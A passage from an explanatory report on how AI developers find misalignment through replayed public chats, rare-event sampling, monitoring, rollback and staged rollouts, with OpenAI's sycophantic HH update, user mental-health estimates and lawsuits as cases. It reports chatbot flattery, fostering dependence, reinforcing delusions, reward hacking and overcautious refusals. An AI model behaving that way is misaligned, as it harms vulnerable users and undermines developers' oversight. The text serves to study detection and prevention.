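Developers can't hand their users' conversations to outside researchers, but researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of them. Rates estimated from these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

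This is better than one might expect from mostly short conversations that are two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the old conversations even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. Estimates were much worse for faults involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. WildChat may also be poorly suited to finding flattery or dependence, since it predates much of the growth in requests for personal advice.

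Sheahan and Carroll also tried searching for faults without a list. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two methods ranked the models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97).

The agreement is surprising, because Petri generates long, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat is full of homework and small talk. Perhaps a model that behaves well in everyday conversations also behaves well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may instead mainly reflect common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. They also worried that the judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but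 it was OpenAI's o3, so its agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

### Searching where trouble is likely

Williams and colleagues suggest finding rarer faults by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the uneven sample. They did not try this themselves, but they cite several recent papers on estimating rare behaviours, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* from 2025.

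The arithmetic is simple. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of conversations mention medication, and that a model endorses a dangerous decision in one in 2,000 of those and one in a million of the rest. The overall rate is about 6 per million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would more often than not contain no case at all. If the developer instead takes 50,000 conversations about medication and 50,000 others, it can expect about 25 cases from the first group. Correcting for the fact that such conversations are only 1% of the total gives

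$$\frac{25}{50{,}000} \times 0.01 = 0.000005$$

or 5 per million. The missing 1 per million comes from conversations that nobody had marked as risky, and the sample would probably contain none of those cases. The method therefore works best when somebody has guessed where the trouble lies.

Software can help testers guess what to look for. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. For GPT-5.5, staff also grouped flagged coding tasks by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong. This replaced broad labels with specific behaviours that had become more common, such as starting work when the user had only asked a question. It is much easier to write a test for a behaviour like that than for "misalignment".

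### What brainstorming still supplies

A developer can't replay conversations with a feature that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company plans to let its chatbot message people first. In all its stored conversations, the user starts. A team could still ask what happens if the chatbot writes to a lonely man every evening, or if he stops answering and it keeps trying. The team could then build simulated users for those cases, and replay real conversations once the feature has been out for a few weeks.

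The same goes for old features that people start using in new ways. OpenAI's stored conversations from early 2024 would have contained relatively few requests for deeply personal advice, so a simulation based on them would have included few such requests. Someone who remembered the companion chatbot Replika could have asked for more of them in the test.

People also have to think about what happens after the conversation. The soup-shop owner's lease and her brother's opinion of the budget don't appear in any transcript, and a grader may find no fault in a pleasant, accurate reply. A premortem about her bankruptcy might lead somebody to list the missing warning as a fault, and graders could then search a million old conversations for the same fault.

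Developers can also get ideas for tests from other companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. A rival could turn each report into a grader and run these graders on its own simulated conversations before its next release.

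## When can a developer rely on monitoring and rollback instead of tests before release?

Even a developer that brainstorms, tests and replays old conversations will release models with faults nobody has found. It could accept this and run the basic checks, then look for faults in how people use an update and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI handled HH roughly this way and began the rollback four days after the first users received the update.

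### The case for learning from release

Some behaviour appears only in real use. People bring a chatbot problems that no tester has imagined, and their habits change, as they did when many began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Jessica, on the Columbia statistics blog, asks whether developers can ever finish a set of tests that covers everything. They may have to search the whole model again for new risks with each new kind of training feedback, which she compares to whack-a-mole, and people may keep changing their minds about what counts as good behaviour. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its evaluations will sometimes "lag behind what we learn in practice".

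Testers also can't run enough conversations to rule out a rare fault. Suppose 10,000 test conversations contain no harmful reply. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number $n$ of clean conversations,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model shows no failures in 10,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. To lower the limit to 100 a day, the tester would need 3 million conversations without a failure. Users of a service that size have 3 million conversations in about 43 minutes.

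The rule also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catches every bad reply. If the grader catches only 43% of them, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for sycophancy in the DarkBench study, the limit rises to 7 in 10,000.

Delaying a release can also hurt people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an October update cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% across several mental health subjects. If OpenAI had spent another two months perfecting its tests, people in distress would have been talking to the worse model during that time.

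### How much harm comes before the withdrawal?

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

$$\text{harm before withdrawal} \approx r \times N \times D$$

Here $r$ is the share of conversations that go wrong, $N$ the number of conversations a day, and $D$ the number of days until staff notice and remove the fault. At 100 million conversations a day, a fault in 1% of them causes 5 million bad conversations in five days, about as long as HH lasted. A fault in one conversation in 100,000 causes only 1,000 a day, but that adds up to 180,000 if nobody notices for six months.

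Rare faults tend to last longer before staff notice them. Suppose staff notice a fault after 200 complaints, and one affected user in 1,000 complains. The fault will by then have spoiled about 200,000 conversations, whatever its rate. Reaching that number takes about five hours at a rate of 1%, and 200 days at a rate of one in 100,000. A quick rollback limits only the harm that comes after staff notice the fault.

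The estimate gets much worse if users like the fault. If only one affected user in 100,000 complains, 20 million conversations will go wrong before the 200th complaint. OpenAI was fortunate with HH because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote, the company's "most vocal users hated it". The people who sent Altman the puzzling emails in March mostly told him how well ChatGPT understood them, so a complaint count would probably have missed them.

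Users who like a fault may also resist its removal. After some complained that GPT-5 was cold, Altman wrote in mid-October 2025 that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. About two weeks later, the company published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of such problems.

A rollback restores an earlier model but doesn't undo what people have already done on the newer one's advice. The soup-shop owner would still be bound by her lease. A rollback also can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. If the chatbot has a memory feature, it may have stored a note that a user is a prophet, and the restored version could still read that note.

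### What monitoring missed in 2025

OpenAI noticed HH's flattery within days but took months to measure the more serious problem of distress among users. Its investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so the company learned about these users mostly from emails, press reports and a lawsuit.

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The conversations began before HH was released, so rolling back that update could not have prevented them. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In early September, the company said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which applied its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*,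 2025). It also started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October, about seven months after the emails to Altman. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
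| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and adding them up would overstate the total. Each figure is also quite uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no rate for false alarms or missed cases.

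Small errors matter a great deal when the signs are this rare. Suppose the true number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is 5 in 10,000. A detector that finds four of them and wrongly flags three other people will report 0.07%. If the true number were instead 21 in 10,000, a detector that missed two thirds of them and raised no false alarms would also report 0.07%. Among 800 million people, the true total would be 400,000 in the first case and about 1.7 million in the second.

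Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range includes everyone who might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted only people who showed signs in a given week, so both figures could be right.

Rarity also makes it hard to judge how well a model responds. If one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, staff must search about 5 million messages to grade 500 replies to them. For this reason, OpenAI also relies on the deliberately difficult tests for emotional reliance and mental health that it introduced in October 2025. Monitoring helped OpenAI develop these tests, but too late to help the people who used ChatGPT in spring 2025.

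### Where the lawsuits stand

The lawsuits over these harms make serious allegations, but the rulings reported by early December 2026 were procedural. None decided whether ChatGPT had caused a death or whether better testing would have prevented one.

In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven new suits in California alleging wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to handle these together with the Raine case. They allege in their petition that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to foster dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy". A San Francisco Superior Court judge granted the request in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which covers 12 cases. OpenAI had supported the request and Adam Raine's father had opposed it, so the order is little evidence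 of which side is likely to win.

The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

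One of the newer lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If their account is right, the safeguards OpenAI added in autumn 2025 failed in this case, but no court has yet tested the family's claims.

In a separate federal case, a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling was about overlap with the state cases and didn't address whether the chatbot contributed to the deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

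Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations.

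Lawsuits are too slow to serve as a warning system. The Raine family sued about four months after Adam's death. By then, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

### A/B tests, volunteers and staged rollouts

A developer can learn how an update affects real users without exposing all of them to it. An A/B test randomly assigns people to the old or new version, so staff can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to the update. Staff could not draw that kind of conclusion from the October estimates, which didn't show how many of the people with signs of psychosis or mania would have had them anyway.

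But the groups have to be big enough. Suppose 0.07% of users show such signs in a week and an update raises this by half. With 10,000 people in each group, staff would expect 7 cases without the update and 10 or 11 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 200,000 in each group, they would expect 140 and 210, a difference of nearly four standard errors. If the update went to 800 million people, the same increase would mean 280,000 more people showing these signs each week.

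Someone also has to look for signs of the failure. OpenAI later admitted that its A/B tests of HH "didn't have the right signals" for sycophancy. A week-long test would miss dependence that takes two months to develop, even if the test were large and had the right signals.

OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. Volunteers know they are trying something new and are more likely than other users to say what they dislike, so they might well have objected to HH before launch. But they aren't a random sample, and few people in crisis will sign up to test a chatbot. Users whose delusions the model has reinforced, such as someone who believes ChatGPT has revealed him to be a prophet, are also unlikely to report this as a fault.

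In a staged rollout, the developer gives the update to perhaps 1% of users first, then 10%, then everyone. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would cause about 30,000 bad ones during a three-day first stage, compared with 5 million in five days of full release. A staged rollout works only if staff examine conversations instead of waiting for complaints. If they waited for 200 complaints, and one affected user in 1,000 complained, the first stage would have to last 20 days. A random sample of 5,000 conversations from the first day would contain about 50 bad ones.

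OpenAI spent a weekend monitoring early usage of HH only after releasing it to everyone, so it could not learn from a small group first. A slower rollout would have limited how many people received HH if somebody had been checking for flattery.

For harms that take longer to appear, the developer could keep a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old version for three months and compare the two groups. It would need to end the comparison early if either version proved clearly more dangerous.

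### Four conditions for waiting

Developers must rely on monitoring to catch faults that nobody has foreseen. If someone has already named a possible fault, waiting until after release to check for it is defensible only under four conditions.

For a developer to rely on monitoring and rollback, the harm should be reversible, because a rollback can't help someone who has already acted on bad advice. Staff should be able to detect the fault within days, even if users enjoy it. Before launch, they should choose the indicator and the level that will trigger a withdrawal. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away a bad sign when ratings are good. The developer also needs a tested way to roll back to a version without the same fault. OpenAI did not meet this last condition when it rolled back to GG, which had the same fault.

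The developer can then work out the worst plausible outcome. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the first stage covers a million conversations a day for three days, that allows up to 900 failures. Most people would accept that many overlong replies, but not that many replies congratulating someone on stopping their medication.

| Fault | Can people undo the harm? | Would staff notice within days? | Is it reasonable to wait for release? |
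|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins too often | Yes | Yes, by counting words | Yes |
| Praising bad poems | Usually | Yes, if they measure praise as well as ratings | Yes, with a small first stage, though a test beforehand is cheap |
| Endorsing a decision to stop medication | Often not | Only with a grader that looks for it | No |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | Slowly, if at all | No, because it builds over weeks | No |

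To detect emotional dependence, a developer needs to run long simulated conversations before launch and then follow real users for months to find out whether they are withdrawing from other people.
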